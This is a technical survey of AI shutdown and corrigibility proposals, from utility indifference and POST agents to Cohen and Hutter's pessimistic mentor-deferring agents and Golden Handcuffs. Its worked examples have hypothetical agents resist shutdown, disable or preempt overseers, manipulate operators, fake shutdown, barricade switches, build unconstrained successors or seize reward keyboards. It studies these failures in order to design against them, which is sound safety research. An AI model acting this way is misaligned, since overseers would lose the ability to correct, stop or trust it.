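### Paying the agent for shutting down

Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010, and Soares and colleagues developed it further. The designers add a payment to the agent's utility whenever somebody presses the shutdown button. The payment makes up exactly for what the agent loses, so the agent has no reason to prevent the press or to cause it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, write the payment as

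$$f = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}]$$

where U_N is the agent's ordinary utility and U_S is a utility function that rewards shutting down. The payment is only a number in the agent's calculations.

Suppose shutting down is worth 0 to an agent before the payment, and continuing to run has an expected value of 8. The payment is then 8, which leaves an expected-utility maximiser indifferent to whether anyone presses the button, though a maximin agent with the same payment may care a great deal.

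| What the agent is unsure of | Worst case for running on | Worst case for shutting down, with payment | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 8 | Leaves the button alone |
| Running on is worth 6 to 10 | 6 | 8 | Seeks shutdown |
| Shutting down is worth 6 to 10 with the payment | 8 | 6 | Prevents shutdown |

In the second row, the worst-case value is 6 + 2g, where g is the chance of a press. An agent that expects a 10% chance of a press would give up to 1.8 to make shutdown certain. In the third row, the worst-case value is 8 − 2g, so the agent would give up to 0.2 to rule out the same 10% chance.

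Designers could fix this by calculating a separate compensating reward for each distribution in the credal set. If continuing to run is worth 6 under one distribution and 10 under another, the rewards are 6 and 10 respectively. Pressing the shutdown button then doesn't change the agent's expected utility under any distribution, so it can't change the worst case. A single reward of 6 would also work at first, but if new evidence raised the worst case for continuing to run to 7, the agent would start to prevent shutdown until somebody recalculated the reward.

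With separate payments, the agent in the running example has no motive to disable an overseer who might press the button out of malice. Leaving the overseer alone is worth 10 whether or not the overseer presses the button, and disabling the overseer is worth 9, so this holds even if the agent can't rule out a 100% chance of hostility. But the payment covers only button presses, so the original 10% threshold still applies to hostile interventions such as rewriting the agent's goals or deleting its work. If the payments covered every kind of damage, the agent would have no reason to protect its work from anyone.

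Utility indifference also has a flaw that pessimism doesn't fix. The agent chooses its early actions as if nobody will press the button, so it has no reason to keep the button working or to build sub-agents that obey it. Jessica Taylor's causal indifference, proposed in 2016, addresses this by having the agent prepare for two imagined worlds, each with a fixed weight: one in which somebody outside its control orders a shutdown and one in which nobody does.

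Fixed weights also work for a maximin agent, because Murphy can't choose the chance of an order and the agent gains nothing by changing it. Taylor's agent may still guard against hostile acts that don't involve an order. But if its defences would also break the shutdown button, the penalty for failing to shut down in the other world can deter it.

Neither kind of indifference gives the agent a reason to keep its overseer well informed. In a test case from Carey and Everitt, an agent earns a bonus for manipulating its operator, who may then fail to request a shutdown even when one is needed. Under both kinds of indifference, the agent manipulates the operator because it counts the bonus and ignores the effect on the shutdown request. A maximin agent would do the same, since the bonus is certain.

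### Agents that don't compare runs of different lengths

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents with Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible history of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. An agent that wants paperclips always picks five over three when the trajectories have the same length, but it picks at random between five paperclips in a short trajectory and five thousand in a long one. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so picking at random counts as lacking a preference.

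Developers train such an agent by reducing its reward for repeatedly choosing the same length and by keeping it from observing or remembering which lengths it chose before. Thornley and colleagues found that this works for simple reinforcement-learning agents.

A deployed agent's plans make early shutdown more or less likely, but they don't fix how long it runs. Suppose that allowing shutdown yields 1 paperclip if the run is short and 3 if it is long, with a 90% chance of a short run. Resisting shutdown yields 0 if the run is short and 2 if it is long, with a 90% chance of a long run. Resisting has the higher expected total, 1.8 paperclips against 1.2. But allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip than resisting at each run length, so a POST agent allows it.

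An agent has the property Thornley calls Neutrality if it never accepts a loss merely to change the chances of different lengths. Neutrality follows from POST together with some conditions that Thornley expects competent agents to meet. The most important is that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't accept a loss to make one of them more likely. For example, someone who likes every flavour on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel equally won't bribe the shop to rig it.

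Neutrality doesn't settle every choice. Suppose one plan earns $1 at the first step and nothing later, while another earns nothing at first and $3 at the second step if the agent is still running. Each plan is better at one length. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent picks plan X over plan Y when

$$\sum_l u_l(X_l) > \sum_l u_l(Y_l)$$

Here X_l is what plan X leads to if the run has length l, and u_l is the agent's utility function for runs of that length. The first plan scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. The probability of each length doesn't appear in the formula. The agent acts like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it will shut down, even though it may know that it can.

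The derivation has four steps:

1. The standard axioms of expected utility, applied within each length, give the agent a utility function for that length.
2. Gambles on a fair coin fix the exchange rate between lengths. If the agent is indifferent between a gamble that improves the short run and one that improves the long run, the two improvements are equally large.
3. A version of Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, one of the conditions in Thornley's earlier theorems, lets utility move between lengths at that rate without changing how good the plan is.
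4. Neutrality and Transitivity give the final ranking.

For example, suppose X scores 1 in a short run and 8 in a long one, while Y scores 3 in both. A third plan scores 1 in a short run and 7 in a long one, and gives each length an equal chance. X is better than this plan by Neutrality. Moving 2.5 from the third plan's long run to its short one gives a new plan that scores 3.5 and 4.5, which the agent likes just as much as the third. The new plan beats Y at both lengths, so X is better than Y.

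### Which of these steps need expected utility?

An agent that gives every plan a single worst-case value can't be a POST agent, because its preferences are complete. A designer could instead use maximin only to compare plans of the same length, but then the first step of Thornley's derivation would fail, because it needs the axiom of independence, which maximin violates. The third step would fail whenever the agent can gain by hedging. The second step would still work for gambles with known probabilities.

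Neutrality is also harder to derive, because a maximin agent can have no preference between two options and still pay to change the chance of getting each. In Ellsberg's example, an agent that knows nothing about urn B is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black, where a winning bet pays 100. Suppose a machine will choose red for it 90% of the time. In the worst case the urn holds no red balls, so the gamble is worth 10. The agent would pay 1 to make the machine choose each colour half the time, because the gamble would then be worth 49 after the payment.

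Designers could avoid this by building Neutrality in directly. The agent would find the worst case separately for each length and then add the results:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_l \min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u_l(\pi) \mid \text{length } l]$$

An action that only changes the probabilities of different run lengths, at some loss to the agent, can't raise this value. In the running example, suppose the hostile intervention is an early shutdown. Leaving the overseer alone is worth 10 in a full run and 0 after an early shutdown, while disabling it is worth 9 in a full run and at most 0 after an early shutdown. The agent therefore leaves the overseer alone, whatever the upper probability of hostility. Murphy no longer controls the probability of hostility, which gave the original agent its motive to disable the overseer.

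Every distribution in the credal set still has to give every length a nonzero probability. Thornley argues that a competent agent never assigns a length zero probability, since no evidence could then change its mind. But a set that allows any chance of shutdown from 0 to 100% includes distributions that give some lengths zero probability, and the formula isn't defined for those distributions. A range from 0.1% to 99.9% would avoid the problem.

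Maximin can also make the agent less useful. If the investment that pays $3 might pay only $1, its worst-case score is 0 + 1 = 1, and the agent takes the dollar now. The agent can still be reckless about shutdown. In one of Thornley's examples, stealing earns $1 more than honest work no matter when shutdown comes, but it makes early shutdown 99% likely. The agent steals because it ignores the chance of shutdown, and planning for the worst doesn't change that. Thornley replies that people can shut such an agent down and retrain it.

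Thornley identifies two exceptions to the agent's neutrality that pessimism may reduce. One arises when surviving an attempt to resist would be evidence that the agent is powerful. Suppose allowing shutdown scores 1 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Resisting scores 0 in a short run and 10 in a long one, because an agent that resists and survives expects to achieve more. Under Neutrality+, the agent resists, because resisting totals 10 and allowing shutdown totals 4. A maximin agent that couldn't rule out a score of only 2 after surviving would allow shutdown, because resisting would then total only 2.

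The other exception is a kind of conditional preemption, in which an agent could build a robot in advance that prevents shutdown only if a coin toss reveals that a valuable opportunity lies ahead. With an even chance of good news, Thornley's agent builds the robot if doing so lowers its score at each length by less than about 0.42. If a maximin agent thinks the chance of good news could be as low as 10%, it plans for that case, and the limit falls to about 0.09.

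### Corrections that leave the length unchanged

Thornley's proposal covers only shutdown, whereas corrigibility as Soares and colleagues defined it also requires the agent to accept changes to itself. If an overseer rewrites the agent's goals without changing when it shuts down, the agent is comparing trajectories of the same length. Under POST, it has ordinary preferences between those, so it may resist the rewrite.

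This is partly by design, because a useful agent has to avoid accidents. Thornley describes a rubbish-collecting robot that will shut down at the fifth step whatever it does. If it crosses a busy road immediately, it has a 50% chance of earning 1 at each of four steps and a 50% chance of being disabled by a car and earning nothing. If it waits a step, it crosses safely and earns 3 in total. Crossing immediately earns 2 on average, so the robot waits.

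The robot would avoid a hostile correction for the same reason. Suppose a maximin version of the agent will shut down at a fixed time, but can't rule out a 15% chance that its overseer will first corrupt its goals and leave it with 0. Leaving the overseer alone is again worth 8.5 and disabling the overseer is worth 9, so the agent disables the overseer, as it would have without POST.

Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a specific signal. Under that definition, an overseer who pulls the plug without sending the signal would be disabling the agent rather than shutting it down, and the agent would have reason to stop them.

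An agent's defences against correction can also block shutdown by accident. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent builds a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Thornley recommends several separate shutdown mechanisms, so that the agent is unlikely to block all of them by chance. This guards against accidents like the factory, but an agent that locks its overseers out to prevent corrections could block every mechanism at once.

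### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi's agent has a reason to accept its overseer's decision even when doing so harms the task. It separately scores deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task, in that order of importance. It then adds the scores with weights that keep the task from outweighing its safety goals.

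The deference score is 1 if the agent waits for the human's decision and −1 if it acts at once or switches itself off. Nayebi proves that every optimal policy waits in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game. The proof holds regardless of what each side knows or how often the human errs, so it covers the cases where Garber and colleagues found that an assistant would bypass its overseer.

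The result also holds for maximin agents. Suppose the task is worth between −1 and 1 and the five weights are 10, 5, 4, 3 and 1, which satisfy Nayebi's conditions in a simple case. Waiting gains 20 points over acting at once on the deference score, while the other scores together can differ by at most 18. Waiting therefore does better under every distribution, and so in the worst case. The agent defers even to an overseer who may be hostile, because the deference score doesn't depend on who is answering.

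The score for the off switch could cause more trouble. It penalises any change in the probability that the switch works:

$$U_2 = -\big|\,P_{\text{before}}(\text{switch works}) - P_{\text{after}}(\text{switch works})\,\big|$$

In Nayebi's single-round game, the agent has no way to guard the switch. Suppose a maximin agent with the same scores could guard it, and couldn't rule out a 60% chance that an intruder would break a working switch. Doing nothing would score −0.6 in the worst case. If barricading the control room lowered that chance to 10%, the score would rise to −0.1. With a weight of 5, this improvement is worth 2.5 points, more than the 2 points the whole task can contribute. The agent would therefore abandon its task to build the barricade, provided the barricade had little other impact.

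The barricade around the agent's off switch might also keep honest overseers out. Under Nayebi's definition, the switch works if a shutdown order would turn the agent off once it arrived, even if no one can send that order. This makes no difference in the single-round game, where the human can always answer, but in a richer environment an agent could disable its overseers by keeping them away from its switch.

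The agent also has no reason to repair a faulty switch. The formula penalises any change in the probability that the switch works, so raising it from 60% to 100% would lower the score as much as an equal reduction would. This conflicts with Soares and colleagues' requirement that agents repair or report such faults. A designer could penalise only reductions, but a maximin agent would then have even more reason to strengthen the switch against every conceivable threat.

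An agent that always defers can still do harm if the human makes bad decisions. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent. To guarantee that this agent does no harm on average, Nayebi assumes that switching it off is safe and that the human switches it off whenever she should.

### Relying on a vigilant human

Those assumptions come from Carey and Everitt, who combine them with obedience in a property called shutdown instructability. It has three parts:

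- **Obedience:** if the human requested shutdown, the agent and any sub-agents would certainly shut down.
- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, stopping the agent has higher expected utility for her than letting it continue.
- **Caution:** stopping the agent has an expected utility of at least 0 for the human.

Caution prevents the agent from making itself indispensable. Without caution, the agent could arrange for a disaster to follow its shutdown, and then even a vigilant human would have no reason to shut it down.

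Carey and Everitt prove that the human can't lose on average if all three conditions hold. The human requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and the agent obeys. The result is therefore at least as good as always stopping the agent, and the caution condition ensures that always stopping is worth at least 0.

The guarantee can fail when the human is sometimes inattentive. Suppose 80% of the agent's tasks are worth 10 each and the other 20% are harmful, worth −100 each. The average value per task is 8 if the human stops every harmful one, but it falls to 0 if she misses 40% of them. A maximin agent that can't rule out a higher miss rate can't guarantee that its work is worth doing.

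Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises reward among policies that meet all three conditions. For a maximin agent, the conditions would have to hold under every admissible distribution. If the agent couldn't rule out a lapse in the human's attention, it would have to restrict itself to work that never needs stopping. It could always shut down at once, which trivially meets the vigilance condition because continuing is never worse than stopping if the agent stops anyway. When this agent doubts that the human is paying attention, its pessimism makes it stay idle rather than disable her.

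An agent might also try to make the human more vigilant. The definition allows it to manipulate her into paying attention if its other actions make up for the harm. A worst-case planner might go further and replace an overseer it can't be sure of with a more reliable one.

A hostile overseer who stops good work still counts as vigilant, because the definition permits unnecessary requests, so an agent bound by these conditions would accept a malicious shutdown. The guarantee no longer applies if a hostile overseer lets harmful work continue, because that overseer isn't vigilant.

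Whether an obedience requirement rules out preemption depends on its exact wording. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker version, which requires only that the agent never disobey an order somebody actually gives. An agent could satisfy it by cutting the cable that carries orders. The full version requires that the agent would obey if somebody gave the order, so an agent that has cut the cable fails it.

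The full version also protects people who change their minds. Carey and Everitt imagine a chatbot that confuses its user into requesting the opposite of what he wants, then does the opposite of what he requests, so it shuts down exactly when he wants it to. But if he came to care about having his requests obeyed, it would still disobey them. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy leaves the human in control under such changes, provided they don't reduce vigilance, if and only if the policy is obedient and ensures vigilance.

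To apply the algorithm directly, designers would need to know the human's true utility function, and if they knew that, they would have much less need for shutdown requests. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits to help the human stay vigilant, and penalising irreversible effects to encourage caution. Approximate vigilance may be enough for an expected-utility maximiser, but a maximin agent would plan for the largest lapse in vigilance that the approximation allowed.

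### Putting shutdown orders above everything else

Benavoli and colleagues describe a shutdown game in which every plan specifies whether the robot shuts down and what it does about its task. The human has already ordered the robot either to shut down or to keep running. The robot can keep to the existing plan, block its shutdown, cause its shutdown, or defer to the human, who then has the first three options. A satisfactory robot never blocks a shutdown the human has ordered and never causes one she hasn't ordered.

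A simple design adds a bonus to any plan that matches the order. The bonus has to exceed anything the robot could gain on its task by disobeying. Suppose each task is worth up to 10 and the bonus is 15. The robot obeys when one task is at stake, but disobeys if that would let it complete two. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed to make the robot disobey, and an infinite bonus would leave it unable to tell a good obedient plan from a bad one.

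Benavoli and colleagues therefore rank plans lexicographically. The robot first compares plans by whether they match the shutdown order, and considers the task only when they tie. The researchers call such utilities non-Archimedean because no number of completed tasks can outweigh one act of obedience. When the robot can defer to the human, they assume that the human may make mistakes about the task but not about the shutdown order.

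When the order is clear, maximin doesn't change how the robot ranks its plans, because each plan either matches the order or doesn't, whichever distribution is correct. But maximin can matter when the order is in doubt. Suppose the robot receives a shutdown order and thinks the chance that it is genuine is between 10% and 80%. Obeying has at least a 10% chance of matching what the human really wants, and ignoring the order has at least a 20% chance, so the robot ignores it. If the chance that the order is genuine could be anything from 0 to 100%, the two options tie, and the robot's preference for continuing its task decides.

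The rule also allows the robot to disable its shutdown button in advance, because blocking shutdown matches the human's order for as long as she wants the robot to keep running. Extending the rule to future orders, by telling the robot to minimise its chance of ever disobeying one, wouldn't prevent this. A maximin robot that couldn't rule out a 0.1% chance of failing to obey could reduce that chance to zero by making sure no order ever came, and no loss on its task would outweigh this. The rule would instead have to require that the robot would obey if somebody gave the order, as Carey and Everitt's full version of obedience does.

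Strict priorities can also stop an agent from acting at all. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive, since any journey could end in a fatal accident. They think shutdown orders are easier to handle because people can prepare for the consequences, for example by having a qualified pilot ready to take over from an autopilot.

### Incomparable options and worst-case rankings

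Benavoli and colleagues also argue that robots need to represent incomplete preferences, because people often have conflicting standards and no fixed way to weigh them. Suppose the two states in the earlier hedging example are two such standards. Continuing is worth 10 by the first and 4 by the second, while shutting down is worth 3 by the first and 9 by the second. Their robot prefers one option to another only if it is better by every standard, so it treats continuing and shutting down as incomparable.

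A maximin agent would treat the standards as it treated the states, comparing the worst value of each option. It would prefer to continue, because the worst value is 4 for continuing and 3 for shutting down. If shutting down scored 2 points higher on both standards, its worst value would be 5, and the agent would seek shutdown instead. The options would remain incomparable for Benavoli and colleagues' robot, because continuing would still be better by the first standard and shutting down by the second.

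Incomparability alone doesn't stop an agent from interfering. With a 50% chance of a press, leaving the button alone is again worth 6.5 by both standards. Preventing the press at a loss of 0.5 is worth 9.5 by one standard and 3.5 by the other. Neither option is better by both standards, so the robot has no reason to favor either and could still prevent the press. Thornley's agents avoid this problem because they won't accept a loss to change the chances of outcomes between which they have no preference.

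When the robot can defer, incomplete preferences help more. Benavoli and colleagues prove that no other option dominates deferring if the human is perfectly rational, even when her standards conflict. If she makes mistakes, the results are the same as for a person with a single standard. A robot that is certain what she wants never defers, and whether an uncertain robot defers depends on the case.

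They also reply to critics who say that AI systems should use sets of probabilities. In their view, a robot can learn with ordinary Bayesian methods and still represent a person whose own beliefs are imprecise. It could even learn that the person plans for the worst case, judging each plan by its lowest expected value, without itself assuming the worst about the person.

### The proposals compared

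| Proposal | Main assumption | Effect of maximin |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | One payment balances running on and shutting down | The agent seeks or prevents shutdown, unless each distribution has its own payment |
| Causal indifference | The agent gives fixed weights to receiving an order and not receiving one | The agent gains nothing by changing the chance of an order, but may resist other interventions |
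| POST | The agent has no preference between runs of different lengths | It still allows shutdown if it finds the worst case within each length, but may block corrections |
| Ranked objectives | The human can always answer | The agent still waits, but may guard its switch too heavily |
| Shutdown instructability | The human is vigilant | The agent does only work that is safe without vigilance |
| Lexicographic obedience | The agent knows whether an order is genuine | It obeys clear orders, but may ignore doubtful ones |
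| Incomparable options | The agent won't pay to change the odds between them | A worst-case ranking makes the options comparable again |

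## Can pessimism be used to make an agent defer?

Pessimism can protect an overseer if it makes the agent wary of unprecedented acts, because disabling an overseer is usually unprecedented. The agent also needs a mentor, a trusted person or policy that takes over when every option looks bad. Researchers have proved that such agents leave unprecedented acts to their mentors. But the guarantee requires a great deal of pessimism, and it weakens once a mentor has disabled an overseer.

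### How Cohen and Hutter's agent decides

Cohen and Hutter's agent has a possibly infinite list of world-models and gives each a probability, which it updates by Bayes' rule. Before each action, it takes models from the list, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a number β. It then finds the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. An agent with a β of 0.95 is "95% pessimistic".

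Raising β can change the agent's choice twice. Suppose it has the following beliefs, with the remaining 5% spread over less probable models.

| World-model | Probability | Value of leaving the overseer alone | Value of disabling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer is honest | 60% | 10 | 9 |
| The overseer is hostile | 25% | 0 | 9 |
| Disabling an overseer ends all reward | 10% | 10 | 0 |

At a β of 50%, the agent considers only the first model and leaves the overseer alone. At 80%, it also considers the second. The worst case is then 0 for leaving the overseer alone and 9 for disabling it, so the agent disables it. At 90%, the agent considers all three models, and both options have a worst case of 0, the lowest possible reward. The agent always lets its mentor decide when its best plan has a worst case of 0, so it does that here.

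A little pessimism can therefore be worse for the overseer than no pessimism. The agent becomes safe only when β is high enough to make it account for its doubts about disabling the overseer, as well as its doubts about the overseer itself.

The agent also defers at random, more often when the mentor might do much better. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world. It defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. For example, the mentor's reward might be 0.8 and the agent's worst case 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the random amount is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the agent has a 15% chance of deferring.

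### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, while its probability of deferring approaches zero. The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's policy are both on the agent's lists, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. It doesn't establish how quickly this happens, so the agent might need the mentor for a very long time.

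The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, choosing heads gives a reward of 1 and choosing tails gives a reward of 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

This result compares the agent's performance with what the mentor could achieve from the agent's current position. An agent that had already ruined its prospects could still match the mentor, because the mentor would be starting from the same bad position, so protection against irreversible mistakes has to come from a separate safety theorem.

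The safety theorem covers any event that has never happened, provided that a computer could detect it within certain limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause event E, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here w(μ) is the agent's initial probability for the true environment μ. The proof uses a twin of μ that is identical until E happens, after which all rewards are 0 forever. The constant c_E is the twin's probability divided by that of μ. No evidence can distinguish the two models until E happens. If β is high enough to keep the twin among the models the agent considers, any plan that causes E has a worst case of 0. The agent then either finds a better plan or defers.

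Designers would need only an upper limit on the computation required to detect the event. They wouldn't have to describe it or even be able to recognise it. In an online account of Cohen and Hutter's work, Cohen gave the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead."

If E is disabling the overseer, the theorem reverses the earlier argument for preemption. In the running example, the agent disabled its overseer only if 10p̄ exceeded 1 + 9q̄, where p̄ was the highest admissible chance of hostility and q̄ the highest admissible chance that the attempt would fail. The twin raises q̄ to 100%, so no value of p̄ can meet the condition. Cohen and Hutter also prove that, with high probability, causing an unprecedented event is not useful to the agent as a means to reward.

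The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If c_E and w(μ) are each one in a thousand, β must be above 99.999999% to keep the risk below 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the agent becomes more confident of the true environment. But even if w(μ) rose almost to 1, β would still need to be about 99.999%.

The theorem also applies only to actions that complete the event E immediately, so it doesn't directly cover an agent that sets a timer to disable the overseer next week. Cohen points out that taking an action that will eventually cause E is itself an event, so the theorem could cover that too. But detecting that event requires predicting an action's consequences, which may take more computation than the limits allow.

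### Cohen and Kosoy compare their theories

In September 2020, Cohen read the first posts on infra-Bayesianism and told Kosoy that they had been thinking along very similar lines. Kosoy disagreed, mainly because Cohen's design assumed that the true environment was one of the agent's hypotheses, whereas infra-Bayesianism didn't.

Cohen accepted that the results relied on the assumption, but replied that the two agents pick actions in a similar way, even though the things proved about them are very different.

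The assumption matters for oversight because Cohen and Hutter's safety proof relies on a twin of the true environment. The proof doesn't apply if the true environment isn't on the agent's list. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* treats a missing true environment as the normal case for an agent in the real world.

Kosoy thought it might be possible to merge the two theories. The result might use a hypothesis under which the agent is guaranteed a minimum reward until someone disables the overseer, and must expect the worst after that. An infra-Bayesian agent with this hypothesis would have a reason to keep its overseer, even without a complete model of the world. Neither Cohen nor Kosoy worked this out in the exchange.

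### The Golden Handcuffs agent

In 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen designed a related agent, called Golden Handcuffs, that maximises expected reward instead of using maximin. It uses the universal prior, the same mixture of computable hypotheses that Wyeth's conjecture concerns. The agent is cautious because it falsely believes that rewards, which always lie between 0 and 1, could be as low as −L, where L is a large number that the designers choose.

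At each step, the agent calculates the highest expected value it could achieve by acting for itself, on a scale from −L to 1. If this value is −1 or lower, a mentor acts instead.

An agent that has only received good rewards has little reason to expect a reward of −L while it does familiar things. But when something happens for the first time, the universal prior assigns some probability to environments in which every later reward is −L. If that probability is P, the agent's predicted value is at most 1 − (L + 1)P. If L is 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough to make the agent defer to a mentor.

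The agent also lets mentors act for periods that start at random, so that it can learn from them. At step t, it starts a period with probability t^(−1/3), which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. The periods slowly get longer. If the agent discounts future rewards by 10% per step, they last about 12 steps at step 1,000 and about 23 at step 1,000,000.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove a bound on how often this agent falls short of its best mentor. For any margin ε, the number of steps in the first T at which it falls short by at least ε grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). Ignoring constants, the bound for a margin of 0.05 is about 2% of the first million steps and about 0.3% of the first billion. As with the earlier agent, the comparison starts from wherever the agent currently is.

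Their safety theorem concerns events that a short program can recognise. If K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

then the agent never causes E while acting for itself until a mentor has caused it. C is a constant that doesn't depend on the event. If E happens anyway, a mentor takes over immediately and can shut the agent down.

### A numerical case

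Dividing the values in the running example by 10 puts them on this agent's scale. Suppose the agent thinks its overseer has a 15% chance of being hostile. If it has no fear of novelty, it values leaving the overseer alone at 0.85 and disabling it at 0.9.

Nobody has disabled an overseer before, so the agent also assigns a 1% chance to disabling it bringing a reward of −L forever. Leaving the overseer in place is familiar, so the agent assigns that outcome a chance of only 1 in 100,000. Disabling is then worth 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.01L, and leaving is worth about 0.85 − 0.00001L.

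| L | Value of leaving | Value of disabling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.89 | The agent disables the overseer |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.79 | The agent leaves the overseer alone |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | −9.1 | The agent leaves the overseer alone |
| 200,000 | −1.15 | −1,999 | A mentor takes over |

The agent no longer prefers to disable its overseer once L exceeds about 4. Above about 185,000, the agent treats even ordinary work as too dangerous, and mentors do everything. The useful range is wide here because disabling the overseer is a thousand times as suspicious as leaving it alone. If the two were equally unfamiliar, raising L would only bring in the mentor and would never make leaving the overseer alone the better option.

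### Would the agent try to avoid takeovers?

These agents have no motive to prevent their mentor from taking over, because they evaluate each plan as if they would carry it out themselves to the end. An agent that expected the takeover might treat it as another interruption to prevent. For example, a plan might earn 0.9 if the agent completed it, but only 0.6 because a mentor will take over halfway. The agent still values the plan at 0.9, so if cutting the mentor's connection would reduce its reward by 0.01, it leaves the connection alone.

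Ebtekar and Cohen compare Golden Handcuffs with an agent that plans as if nobody will ever press its shutdown button. That agent won't put any resources into protecting itself from the button. But it might learn that people expect the button to work and would scrap an agent that kept running after a press. It might then pretend to shut down when someone pressed the button, and look for ways to persuade people or gain power so that it no longer had to pretend. Ebtekar and Cohen expect Golden Handcuffs to be more robust because the agent's own predictions trigger the mentors' takeover, so the mentors can deal with failures that nobody foresaw.

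A similar problem could still arise if people react to takeovers. For example, if they suspended the agent's work for a day after each one, the agent might notice that certain situations led to lost days. It would then have an ordinary reason to interfere with the people responsible, even though it never planned for the takeover itself.

Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor could then take control of the original agent but be unable to stop the successor. In principle, building a successor is an unprecedented event that the agent should leave to its mentors. But if the mentors often write software, the program that recognises the event has to distinguish a dangerous successor from ordinary software. That takes a longer program, which requires a larger L.

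### When mentors have disabled monitoring

Mentors sometimes have good reasons to disable monitoring, such as replacing a faulty camera. Once a mentor has done so, disabling monitoring is no longer unprecedented. If Cohen and Hutter's agent receives good rewards afterwards, that rules out the twin model in which disabling monitoring ends all reward.

Golden Handcuffs has some protection left. The agent can cause an event for the nth time while acting for itself only if

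$$n\,\big(\log_2(n+1)\big)^2 > L \cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}$$

If the right-hand side is 100, n has to be at least 10, so the theorem still protects the monitoring until it has gone down nine times.

Both theorems can also cover narrower events. If mentors have disabled monitoring only during scheduled maintenance, disabling it at any other time is still unprecedented. But if the program that recognises this narrower event is 10 bits longer, the right-hand side falls from 100 to about 0.1, and the theorem doesn't rule out even the first occurrence. Designers would need an L about 1,000 times as large to restore the original protection.

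The guarantees also assume that mentors never cause the bad event themselves. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that researchers need to study how feasible this is, because each mentor inherits the results of earlier actions by the agent and other mentors. For instance, an agent's work might overload the monitoring system and leave a careful mentor no choice but to turn it off, which would set a precedent.

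Making the agent imitate its mentor might be simpler, but it may not keep an advanced agent under control. Developers often do something similar with language models, by penalising a model for straying too far from the predictions of a trusted base model. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, showed that this penalty may not constrain an advanced agent if the base model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy, because a predictor that is unsure what a person would do in a new situation has to give some probability to things the person would never do. They also trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the problem is plausibly relevant in practice, although current systems were too weak to show it exactly. They propose instead that the agent avoid anything the trusted person might not do, which keeps it cautious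 when it doesn't know what that person would do.

### When the overseer is unfamiliar

Fear of novelty can also work against an overseer. Suppose the Golden Handcuffs agent gets a new overseer and sees a 2% chance that working under them will bring −L forever. Leaving the new overseer alone is then worth 0.98 × 0.85 − 0.02L. The value of disabling them depends on whether mentors have disabled overseers before.

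| L | Leave the new overseer alone | Disable them, without precedent | Disable them, with many precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 100 | −1.17 | −0.11 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | −19.2 | −9.1 | 0.89 |

Without a precedent, the agent disables the new overseer when L is 0 or 100. When L is 1,000, both options are worth less than −1, so a mentor decides. With many precedents, the agent disables the new overseer at all three values of L without deferring to the mentor, because it has a familiar option that looks good.

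Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem provides a partial defence. If a short program can recognise the arrival of a new overseer, and L is large enough, the arrival lowers the value of everything the agent might do next, including things it has often done. A mentor then takes over at once, and if the mentor continues for a while, working under the new overseer becomes familiar too. The defence is weaker if the change is hard to recognise, as when an intruder gradually takes over the oversight system.

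These agents may be as pessimistic as the agent that fears its overseer, but about different things. They assume the worst about new countermeasures and trust whatever has worked before, whereas the agent that fears its overseer trusts its own countermeasures and assumes the worst about what people will do. These agents also have someone to turn to when both options look bad.

The difference is clearest if the overseer really is hostile. The agent that fears its overseer would save 9 by acting first. Cohen and Hutter's agent, if sufficiently pessimistic, would probably do nothing drastic unless its mentor did, and could lose everything. One reader online called this an interesting kind of conservatism, because even extreme circumstances can't prompt the agent to take extreme action. The design is meant to give an honest overseer an agent that doesn't take such action on its own.

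### Tampering with feedback

Overseers usually control an agent partly by rewarding it, so an agent can escape control by seizing the source of its rewards. Cohen and Hutter imagine an operator in Oxford who types in the agent's rewards. The agent might have one theory in which rewards depend on how satisfied the operator is, and another in which they depend only on which keys somebody presses. The theories make the same predictions until the agent takes over the keyboard.

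Suppose the agent gives the keyboard theory 90% and the satisfaction theory 10%. Honest work is worth 0.8 under both. Seizing the keyboard is worth 1 under the keyboard theory and 0 under the satisfaction theory. Its expected value is 0.9, so an expected-reward maximiser seizes the keyboard. A 95% pessimistic agent considers both theories, values seizing the keyboard at its worst case of 0, and works honestly.

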